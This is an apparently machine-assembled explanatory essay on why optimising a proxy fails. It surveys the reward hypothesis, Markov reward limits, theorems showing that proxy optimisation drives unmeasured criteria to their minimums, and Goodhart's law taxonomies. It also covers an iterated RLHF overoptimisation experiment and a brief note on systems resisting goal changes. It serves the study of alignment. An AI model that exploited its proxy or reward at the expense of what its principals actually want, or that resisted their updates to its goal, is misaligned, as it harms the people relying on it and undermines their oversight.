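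Hedden and Nebel doubt that a common scale is always available. They think it is nonsensical to compare how much someone knows with how much pleasure that person feels. The criteria may not even allow the same kind of measurement: one might have a true zero, as length does, while another only puts things in order. They discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya on groups of criteria that can't be compared with each other. Under conditions similar to Arrow's, plus a ban on abrupt jumps in the ranking, any rule must ignore every group except one. Hedden and Nebel reject the theorem's requirement that the ranking stay the same when each group's scores are separately converted into other units, so they don't conclude that overall judgements are impossible. Rejecting it seems reasonable, since someone who switches from metres to feet can adjust the weight given to length to match.

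### Values that may have no exchange rate

Suppose someone is choosing between two successful careers, as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and judges neither to be better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better-paid legal career would beat the musical one. Yet many people who can't choose between the careers would still be unable to after the pay rise. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, concluded that neither career is better and that they aren't equal either. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the main replies:

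- One career may really be better, and the person doesn't know enough about them to tell.
- "Better" may be vague, like "bald", so that it is indeterminate which career is better. John Broome defends this view, though his main argument relies on a principle that has met many counterexamples.
- The careers may be "on a par", which Chang proposes as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

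Chang supports this last reply with the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they seem too different to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang argues that a small difference in the same skill can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics dispute the argument, and its key assumption is open to the usual doubts about reasoning through long chains of small steps.

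A numerical score cannot represent Raz's or Chang's relation, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal, and the smallest improvement breaks a tie. A principal could represent hesitation with a range of acceptable weights, and rank one option above another only if it scores higher under every weight in the range. If *w* can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, report A scores between 3 and 7 while C always scores 4, so neither ranks higher. Raising C's accuracy to 5 improves its score under every weight, but only to between 4.3 and 4.7, so the two reports remain unranked. This reproduces the small improvement argument quite well. But a system that has to produce one report still needs another rule for choosing between them, and a training algorithm that uses a single reward needs a number.

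### Whether one reward can express any goal

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what this assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The hypothesis then holds, for a reward that depends only on the latest step, if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

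- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, one is preferred or the two are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** preferences don't go in circles.
- **Independence:** if *A* is at least as good as *B*, this stays true when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.
- **Continuity:** if *B* lies between *A* and *C* in value, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ, which may depend on the step but not on the futures.

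The first four axioms are those of expected utility theory, and they guarantee that some function *u* gives every history a value. One can then always define the reward for a new step as the amount by which it raises *u*, but this may require a perfect memory of everything so far. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, because the value of a step *t* followed by a history *h* becomes *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*), where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step.

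The disputes about combining criteria are also disputes about the axioms. If some careers are truly incomparable, completeness fails. Absolute priorities conflict with continuity. For example, if safety has absolute priority over punctuality, arriving a minute earlier is not worth even the smallest added chance of a crash. Most people who drive to work accept such a chance, so continuity is more plausible than it first sounds.

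Minimum requirements can break independence when they apply to averages. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example, which can be illustrated with invented numbers for a taxi company. The company wants speed but requires an average safety score of at least 0. Driving style A has speed 5 and safety 0, and style B has speed 8 and safety −2, so the company must prefer A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the taxis use the chosen style or a very cautious one with speed 1 and safety 2. With A, the averages are speed 3 and safety 1. With B, they are speed 4.5 and safety 0, so B now meets the requirement and the company switches to it because it is faster. This switch makes sense for something like a pollution budget, but it is harder to justify for passenger safety, because passengers on B days are in as much danger as they would be if the taxis used B every day.

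Some tasks that sound simple can't be expressed by the standard form of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. One is "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do. The other requires the agent to take different actions in two situations. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and must turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. Let *l*₁ and *r*₁ be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and *l*₂ and *r*₂ those in the second. The acceptable routes earn *l*₁ + *r*₂ and *r*₁ + *l*₂, and the unacceptable ones earn *l*₁ + *l*₂ and *r*₁ + *r*₂. The two acceptable routes have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

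Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small simulated environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, a Markov reward could not express some of the tasks. This limit is fairly easy to get around. For example, a robot that remembers its first turn can be rewarded for then turning the opposite way. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others handles this kind of example by adding more information to the description of the situation.

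Skalse and Abate (2024) proved, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, that a single Markov reward can rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce a rule that gives some criteria absolute priority over others, ranks by the worst criterion, counts how many thresholds are met, or maximises one criterion subject to a minimum on another.

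The result is only about expected totals, so a developer who wants balanced reports can still give each report a reward equal to the lower of its two scores. Report C then earns 4 and the others earn nothing. But no single reward can rank ways of working by the lower of two *averages*. By that standard, tossing a coin between A and B gets 5, because its averages are (5, 5). Always producing C gets 4, and always producing A or always producing B gets 0. The coin toss would therefore need a higher expected reward than both A and B, but its expected reward is halfway between theirs. Skalse and Abate also require the reward to put every way of behaving in the right order. A suitable reward always exists if it only has to make one chosen behaviour the best, and that behaviour is a fixed response to each situation.

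In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue for giving systems several rewards and keeping them separate. They were responding to David Silver, Sutton and others, who had proposed that maximising one reward is enough to produce intelligence and had noted that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that such combinations miss parts of the Pareto front and can't express absolute priorities. They add that a system that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly when its principal's priorities change, while a system that has only seen the total has little information to help it adapt. This advantage would remain even if one reward could express every goal.

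Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that an animal's drives can't be combined into one signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion but concedes that having many drives proves little, since a single reward can weight them differently as the animal's condition changes. It argues instead that drives are minimum requirements, because too little water or too much heat is fatal, and that no single reward can represent a goal made up of such requirements. That claim looks too strong, because a reward of 1 for staying within every limit and 0 otherwise represents the goal of surviving with the highest possible probability. This reward fails only if the animal should treat every probability of survival above some level as equally good.

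Miura proved that several rewards can express goals that no single reward can. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that each of these additional goals violates at least one of their axioms. Mathematics can't settle whether rationality requires those axioms, and so whether Miura's result counts against the reward hypothesis or against the goals. Separate rewards also leave the specification incomplete, since the system still needs a rule for choosing when they conflict.

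### No formula, or an unknown one

The claim that no formula exists is different from the claim that nobody knows the formula, and the arguments above support the two to different degrees. If values are incomparable or goals break the axioms, no single reward would capture what the principal wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that a true reward function exists, with a value between −1 and 1 for every outcome, but that it is "too complex to codify exactly", so the system has to optimise a proxy.

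The positive theorems still require the designer to know what they want. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient method for constructing a reward from preferences that satisfy their axioms, but those preferences must already exist. Abel and colleagues' algorithm finds a Markov reward whenever one exists, but the designer must first specify the environment and which behaviour is acceptable. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who is unsure where the system will operate may not be able to write one. Even a correct reward function need not be unique. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that two reward functions express the same goal if they produce the same preferences.

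The two claims call for different responses. If a formula exists but nobody knows it, asking people to compare more outcomes should improve the estimate. If no formula exists, more questions will eventually produce arbitrary or inconsistent answers, and a developer who fits a single score to them is making a decision on the principal's behalf. It can be hard to tell these cases apart. A person who hesitates between two careers, for example, may lack information or may have no exchange rate between the criteria. When the stakes are high, it is therefore safer to show the principal several options from the Pareto front than to choose one by formula.

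## What happens to criteria the measure leaves out

A principal may know how much every criterion matters but be unable to measure some of them. A school, for example, can easily test arithmetic but has no comparable test for kindness. An *unmentioned criterion* is one that belongs to the true objective but not to the proxy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a simple mathematical model in which a system that optimises the proxy pushes unmentioned criteria as low as they can go, because every criterion draws on the same limited resources.

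### One budget for everything

In the model, an outcome is a list of numbers (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ), one for each criterion, where higher is better. Raising any of these numbers raises both the true value *U*(*s*) and the cost *C*(*s*). The cost must stay within a fixed budget, which might represent money, time or people's attention. Each criterion also has a minimum value.

The proxy depends on only some of the criteria and increases with each of them. An AI system gradually changes the world, always staying within the budget, until the proxy reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about the system. It need not be hostile to the principal or use any particular algorithm.

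By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every criterion the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly, which would free some of the budget without affecting the proxy, and then use that budget to raise a measured criterion, which would increase the proxy. The proxy would therefore not yet be at its maximum, and the process would not have finished.

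The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this tendency informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and compared the result to King Midas's wish.

The proof relies heavily on the shared budget. In the model, lowering one criterion never makes another harder to achieve. But if people leave a website when its discussions turn nasty, an owner who sacrifices the community's well-being loses advertising revenue too. The theorem doesn't apply to criteria that support each other in this way, and applies best to those that compete for something scarce, such as an employee's time when only some duties earn a bonus.

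### A recommender system with four criteria

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that decides which posts to show people. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement (such as meaningful conversations), the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each of these gets a score, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality can be measured at some expense, so the designers use the sum of these two scores as the proxy.

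The original example gives no starting point or minimums. Suppose that no score can go below 0 and that the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 80, so some of the budget is unused. The system raises revenue and engagement equally until it has used up the budget, then lowers diversity and well-being equally to make room for further gains in revenue and engagement.

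| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Budget used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best outcome | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the best | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first stage does not reduce diversity or well-being. After that, every gain in the proxy reduces them, and the trade-off gets steadily worse. A small change *d* in a score *s* changes its square by about 2*sd*, so raising a high score takes more resources than raising a low one by the same amount. When revenue is 3.7 and diversity is 6, giving up a tenth of a point of diversity raises revenue by 0.16 points, which is a good trade. When both are 5, the exchange is even. When revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, giving up a tenth of a point of diversity raises revenue by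 only 0.014 points, but the system still makes the trade because the proxy includes the gain and not the loss. Over the last stage, the proxy rises by 0.14 and true value falls by almost 1.9.

The designers can't detect the turning point from the proxy, which rises throughout. The proxy is a good measure up to (5, 5, 5, 5), and anyone who checked it against the true value until then would see both rise.

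The outcome depends on how many criteria the proxy includes. If the designers could also measure diversity and added it to the sum, the system would end at about (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0). That is worth 17.3, which is less than the best outcome but more than the starting point. If the proxy were revenue alone, the system would end at (10, 0, 0, 0), worth only 10.

### When the loss has no limit

True value never falls very far in this example, but Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it can fall without limit. For any level *u*, however low, fully optimising the proxy brings true value to *u* or below if an unmentioned criterion has a low enough minimum.

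This holds for every proxy that leaves something out if and only if the problem meets a compactness condition. For every level *u*, the states that are possible with the available resources and worth at least *u* must form a compact set, one that includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must then eventually reach states that either require more than the available resources or are worth less than *u*. The condition does not include the criteria's minimums.

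In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two criteria, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, and the two are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone and beauty can't go below 0, the system ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a total of 4.25. If beauty can go down to −100, the system lowers it that far to raise happiness by another 0.07, to 4.32, and the total falls to about −96.

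The proof of this half of Theorem 2 builds on the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states worth at least *u*, one has the maximum proxy score. Starting from that state, the system can lower an unmentioned criterion slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one, as long as the minimum is low enough to allow it. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least *u*. Once the system's proxy score stays above that maximum, the system can only be in states worth less than *u*.

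Compactness fails if a trade stays worthwhile no matter how far it is taken. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true value is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Giving up a unit of *x* always allows another unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much. The proxy leaves out *x*, but optimising it still leads to the best state the constraint allows, whatever the minimum values of *x* and *y* are.

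Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for cases where trades get worse as they continue. They define the *sensitivity* of a criterion as (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ), which is roughly how much true value the system would gain by putting a little more of the budget into that criterion. In the recommender example this is 1/(2*s*ᵢ), so it falls as the score rises. If every criterion's sensitivity falls towards zero in this way, and a few technical assumptions hold, the problem is compact. Diminishing returns and rising costs are common, so this part of the theorem is not very restrictive.

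The recommender doesn't quite fit Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an example. Squares increase again below zero, so a diversity score of −3 would use as much of the budget as a score of 3. The system would have no reason to go below zero even if it could, and true value would still end at 14.1. The general result still holds, because Neth's budget has the shape the theorem requires and can produce losses of any size.

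*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, uses the strong version of the result, in which optimisation trades arbitrarily large losses in whatever the proxy omits for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. This is accurate for happiness and beauty when beauty has no minimum. In the recommender, however, diversity and well-being can lose at most the 12 points they had at the start.

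### Neth's objections and replacement conditions

Neth makes two objections to using Theorem 2 to explain why proxies fail. The first is that the theorem shows optimising a proxy would be terrible if some unmentioned criterion could fall far enough, but perhaps none can. Suppose that happiness and beauty both start at 2, for a total of 4, and neither can go below 0. The system ends with a total of 4.25, which leaves the principal slightly better off than if it had done nothing. The system may well have overoptimised, since it could have raised happiness to 4 without touching beauty, for a total of 6, before starting to trade beauty away.

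This objection is correct, since many real criteria have a natural minimum. A feed can't be less diverse than the same post repeated forever, and a research group can't publish fewer than zero original papers. But a minimum only protects the principal if the outcome at that minimum is tolerable. It wouldn't be if the omitted criterion were the number of people alive, which has a minimum of zero.

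The second objection is that compactness rules out any true value function that is bounded below, meaning there is a limit to how bad things can get. If every state is worth at least *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is the set of all feasible states. Ignoring the minimums, this set is unbounded, because making things worse never uses up resources. So the set isn't compact, and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee.

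Neth's example replaces the total *t* = *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks states in the same order, and a system that optimises happiness alone still ends in the same corner. A theorem that applies to only one version therefore doesn't explain why the proxy fails. Neth adds that unbounded values also cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty, which is an independent reason to avoid them.

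In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions that work together with Theorem 1:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state with the highest possible true value, at least one unmentioned criterion is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned criterion is above its minimum at the start, and every affordable state in which that criterion is at its minimum is worse than the start.

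Under Minimal Balance, optimising the proxy can't lead to the best outcome, because it ends with every unmentioned criterion at its minimum (Theorem 1), and no best outcome has them all there. We can't conclude from this whether the principal ends up better or worse off than at the start. For example, when happiness and beauty both start at 2, Minimal Balance holds and the principal still gains a little.

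When the Actual Balance condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the principal worse off than at the start. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a total of 6. The best feasible state without any beauty is worth only 4.25, so the condition holds. If both start at 2, the total is only 4, which is less than 4.25, and the condition fails.

Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from worse to better, so neither condition needs true value to be a precise quantity. This is an advantage over compactness, especially if there is no exact rate for trading some criteria off against others.

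Actual Balance is stronger than it needs to be. In the recommender, it fails at the starting point (2, 2, 6, 6), which has a true value of 16, because a state with no well-being could still be worth 17.3 if the other three scores were each about 5.8. The same is true of diversity. True value still ends at 14.1, because the proxy omits both diversity and well-being, and the system pushes both to zero. It would be enough for the start to be better than every feasible state in which *all* the unmentioned criteria are at their minimums.

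Given Theorem 1, either version comes close to assuming the conclusion. They still help clarify the dispute, because they show that whether a proxy does harm in the long run depends on how good things already are and how much of that comes from things nobody is measuring. Neth finds it plausible that the present state of the world is at least somewhat balanced. A university department, for example, already produces some significant papers, and no number of trivial ones would make up for losing them. In a famine, however, a relief agency that only maximised the calories it delivered might well leave people better off, because there is so little else to lose.

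Neth also defines two measures of the loss from optimising a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best achievable true value minus the true value that results from optimising the proxy. In the recommender example it is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9, which is how much a principal would gain by discovering the true objective and optimising that instead. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting true value minus the true value after optimising the proxy, here 16 − 14.1 = 1.9. It measures the loss compared with leaving things alone, and is negative if optimising the proxy has raised the true value.

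These results all describe the end of the process. They don't show how soon true value starts to fall, or whether it rises first, because the model doesn't specify which path the system takes. Neth acknowledges this limit.

Catastrophe is still possible in other models that limit how bad things can get. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, true value has a lower limit, so Neth's second objection doesn't apply. The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with a system that has no information about its environment or its designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursued an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world completely and do far more damage. The paper gives conditions under which a capable enough system causes a catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an impractically large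 amount of information about the true goal. It also says it is unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's would be easy to avoid.

### A complete list with the wrong weights

The model covers only proxies that leave criteria out. Neth points out that a proxy can also include every criterion but combine them too simply, for example by adding up scores that should be weighted differently. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In its model, training is good enough to give the system a goal that includes everything people care about, but the system may trade those things off against each other at the wrong rates.

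They proved that when the achievable scores are bounded, some proxy of this kind can bring true value down to *η* or below if and only if a state on the Pareto front has a true value of *η* or less. For example, suppose a restaurant's success depends on both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. An AI system that manages the ingredients budget could give weight to both and still maximize the number of meals while customers hate the food.

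A proxy that includes every criterion but weights them badly can do worse than one that leaves some out. Suppose the recommender's proxy includes all four scores but gives revenue a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1. With this budget, the system ends with scores proportional to the weights, about (9.9, 1, 1, 1). This outcome is worth 12.8, compared with 14.1 for the proxy that ignored diversity and well-being.

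Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, and they say this doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. They also observe that a system that values every criterion will end up on the Pareto front. This guarantee is weak, because in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model every state that uses the whole budget is on the front, including (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0).

### Changing the proxy over time

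Theorems 1 and 2 apply to a proxy that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also look at what a principal could achieve by keeping some criteria fixed or by replacing the proxy as the world changes.

If the system could keep every unmentioned criterion exactly at its current level, a suitable proxy would go up only when true value did. The recommender would use up its spare budget, reach (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6) and stop there, at 19.5. This is safe, but the principal misses the remaining improvement.

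Alternatively, the principal could check the state of the world at regular intervals and then give the system a new proxy or switch it off. This isn't enough by itself, because a wasteful system might destroy most of the feed's diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the next check. With the worst possible system, the principal can do no better than to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which reduces unmentioned criteria only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

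With an efficient system, the principal should choose a proxy made up of the criteria that currently have the highest sensitivity. Small enough steps will then increase true value. In the recommender, revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start because they have a sensitivity of 1/4, compared with 1/12 for the other two criteria. The principal has to update the proxy before this order changes, so the system must not resist changes to its goal or alter the world faster than people can react.

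This method can stop short of the best outcome. If the system happened to make its gains by reducing well-being alone, revenue, engagement and well-being could all end up at 4.6, with diversity still at 6. Those three criteria would then tie for the highest sensitivity, and no choice of two would be certain to improve the outcome further. The total would be 19.9.

To reach the optimum, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two methods. At each step the proxy contains only the most sensitive criterion and the least sensitive one, and the system holds everything else fixed. In the recommender, this means pairing the lowest score with the highest:

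1. Revenue (2) and diversity (6) both move to 5.5, and true value rises from 16 to 18.95.
2. Engagement (2) and well-being (6) both move to 4.5, for a total of 19.90.
3. One score of 5.5 and one of 4.5 both move to 5, for a total of 19.95.
4. The remaining two do the same, and the system reaches the best outcome, 20.

None of these proxies includes more than two of the four criteria. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the method always converges to the best outcome that resources allow if true value has no increasing returns, resource use rises at a steady or increasing rate, and the problem is compact. A series of incomplete goals can therefore reach an outcome that no single incomplete goal could reach in this example.

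Neth replies that the method assumes the principal doesn't have the problem that makes a proxy necessary. Different criteria enter the proxy at different times, so the principal must be able to measure all of them. Choosing the right pair also requires knowing the sensitivity of each criterion, and therefore how much each one contributes to true value. The system also has to hold the remaining criteria fixed, which is hard to do or check if nobody can measure them. A principal who could do all this could probably have given the system the true objective instead.

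The reply is convincing against the optimality result but less damaging to the general idea. Neth agrees that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent it from failing, and even defends people who "move the goalposts" when an AI system passes a test of intelligence, because a test is a proxy and it is reasonable to replace one that a system can pass without being intelligent. A principal could also stop optimising once things get worse, but would need some way to notice that they had.

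Developers of language models already update their proxies by collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this on a small scale in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each of four rounds, a small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between the answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these choices, then trained the language model to score well on it.

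After one round, heavy optimisation made the answers score much worse on the large model. The gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed in later rounds, but most versions of the method improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from keeping the choices from all previous rounds and restarting the language model from its original state each time. When the researchers instead continued training an overoptimised model, it often failed to recover.

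This experiment partly answers Neth, because the large model could compare whole answers without measuring each criterion separately. But the same model also defined what counted as a good answer, so everything that mattered to the final result also affected its choices as judge. Human judges overlook things, and a criterion they overlooked in every round would stay out of the proxy no matter how often the developers updated it.

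## How a correlated measure stops tracking the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems are about proxies that ignore some criteria. But a proxy can reflect everything the principal cares about and still be inaccurate. Such a proxy may correlate well with the true objective, so that better outcomes tend to get higher scores. A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. It describes a whole population, most of which is ordinary, but optimisation picks out the few members with the highest scores, and the relationship can be quite different among them.

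### Four ways an interview score can fail

Suppose a company interviews job applicants, scores each out of 100 and hires the highest scorers. In the past, people who scored higher have generally done better work. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that can weaken this relationship once the company relies on it.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because a score reflects the quality of an applicant's work plus some error, such as the effect of a question that happened to suit them. Someone with a very high score has probably been both good and lucky, so on average they will turn out less good than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure.

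*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when the highest scores come from unusual cases where the old relationship doesn't hold. If past employees all scored between 50 and 80, the company knows very little about people who score 98. It may have assumed that quality keeps rising with the score, when quality levels off above 80. Or the highest scores may have a different cause. Perhaps most people who score 98 have had dozens of recent interviews because no employer keeps them for long.

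*Causal Goodhart* occurs when the company tries to change scores instead of just using them to choose applicants. Suppose experience makes people calm, and calm people interview well. If the company gives every applicant a relaxation session, scores will go up, but nobody will be better at the job. The scores will also be a worse guide to experience, because everyone will be calm. In a cruder version, an interviewer adds ten points to the scores.

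*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other people with their own aims. Applicants who find out what the interviewers are looking for can rehearse it or lie. A recruitment agency paid for each placement can do harm without lying, by putting forward only clients who interview better than they work. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate category, the "cobra effect", for cases where the principal's own incentive causes the behaviour. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where officials supposedly paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The company would have the same problem if it paid its recruiters a bonus for every applicant who scored over 80 and they began coaching applicants.

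These mechanisms often occur together, but only the adversarial one requires anybody to want something different from what the company wants.

### Selecting for luck

The size of the regressional effect is easy to calculate if quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let *μ* be the average score, which is also the average quality, and let σ_Q² and σ_E² be the variances of quality and error. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) The expected quality of an applicant who scores *s* is then

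*μ* + (*s* − *μ*) × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose the average is 60, and the standard deviation is 6 for quality and 8 for error. The variances are 36 and 64, so the share is 36/100, or 0.36, and the correlation between score and quality is its square root, 0.6. An applicant who scores 85 is 25 points above average and has an expected quality of 60 + 0.36 × 25 = 69, so the expected error in the score is 16 points.

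If 100 people apply, the top score will be about 85 on average. The best worker among them will have a quality of about 75, but the company will usually hire someone else. With 1,000 applicants, the top score rises to about 92, while the top scorer's expected quality rises to only about 72. Hiring the top scorer is still the best choice the company can make with the information it has. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this mechanism isn't really Goodhart's law. That seems fair for the normal case, since the score remains useful for choosing people. But the company would be wrong to take a score of 85 at face value and plan for an employee of that quality.

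Decision analysts call this mistake the *optimiser's curse*, a term from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets 0. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the simulated figures but confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options get further apart.

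Their remedy is to adjust each estimate using what was known beforehand about the options and how reliable the estimates are. The formula for interview scores makes this adjustment when it replaces 85 with 69.

*Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the reference site Arbital, points out that the curse also favours the options people know least about. Suppose five options are each worth $10, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. About nine times in ten, the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad options. Smith and Winkler's remedy would correct this if the chooser knew how unreliable each estimate was. But if the chooser misjudges the reliability of some estimates, a search through enough options will tend to find the ones where that mistake matters most.

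Arbital predicts that an AI system whose goal only approximates human values will select overrated outcomes in the same way, but acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly explained exactly when this happens. It does not always happen, because in the normal case the option with the highest score still has the highest expected value.

### When very large errors are not so rare

One important factor is how often very large errors occur. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function as *x* grows. Formally, e^(*tx*) × P(error > *x*) goes to infinity for every positive *t*. Financial returns are a standard example. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is very large.

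The table compares two interviews. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One interview has a normal error, and the other has a heavy-tailed error that exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1. The two errors have the same variance and are independent of quality, so both interviews' scores have a correlation of about 0.76 with quality.

| Share of applicants who pass | Their average quality, normal error | Their average quality, heavy-tailed error |
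|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 9.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.1% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.11% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.013% | 3.0 | 0.15 |

With moderate selection, the two interviews work about equally well. As the company gets more selective, the normal interview keeps finding better people, but the people who pass the heavy-tailed one end up almost average.

In the last row, an applicant needs a score of at least 20 to pass the heavy-tailed interview. Someone of average quality needs an error of at least 20, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000. Someone one standard deviation better needs an error of at least 19, which is only 17% more likely. Quality therefore has hardly any influence on who gets an extremely high score. With a normal error, the same difference in quality would make such a score billions of times more likely.

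Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. Let *V* be true value and *X* an independent error. If *X* is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense than the one above, and very large values of *V* are sufficiently rarer than very large values of *X*, then

E[*V* | *X* + *V* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*] as *t* → ∞.

As the threshold rises, the average true value of the outcomes that pass it returns to the average for all outcomes. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since the principal does no worse than by choosing at random. If the tail of *X* is instead lighter than any exponential and *V* has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for training that penalises a system for moving away from its normal behaviour.

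*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between score and true value among only the top scorers. It calls Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation falls to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and *strong* when it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful. With normal distributions, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. It can become negative if true value has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, like the 1/*x*³ in the table.

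With that error distribution, errors of at least *x* average 1.5*x*. Applicants of quality 0 need an error of at least 20 to pass a threshold of 20, so those who pass score 30 on average. Applicants of quality 1 need an error of at least 19, which averages 28.5, so those who pass score 29.5 on average. Among the applicants who pass, the weaker ones score higher on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the case with limited true value to derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the overall correlation is *ρ*, the principal shouldn't select a smaller share than √(1/*ρ*² − 1). That limit is about half of all candidates for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

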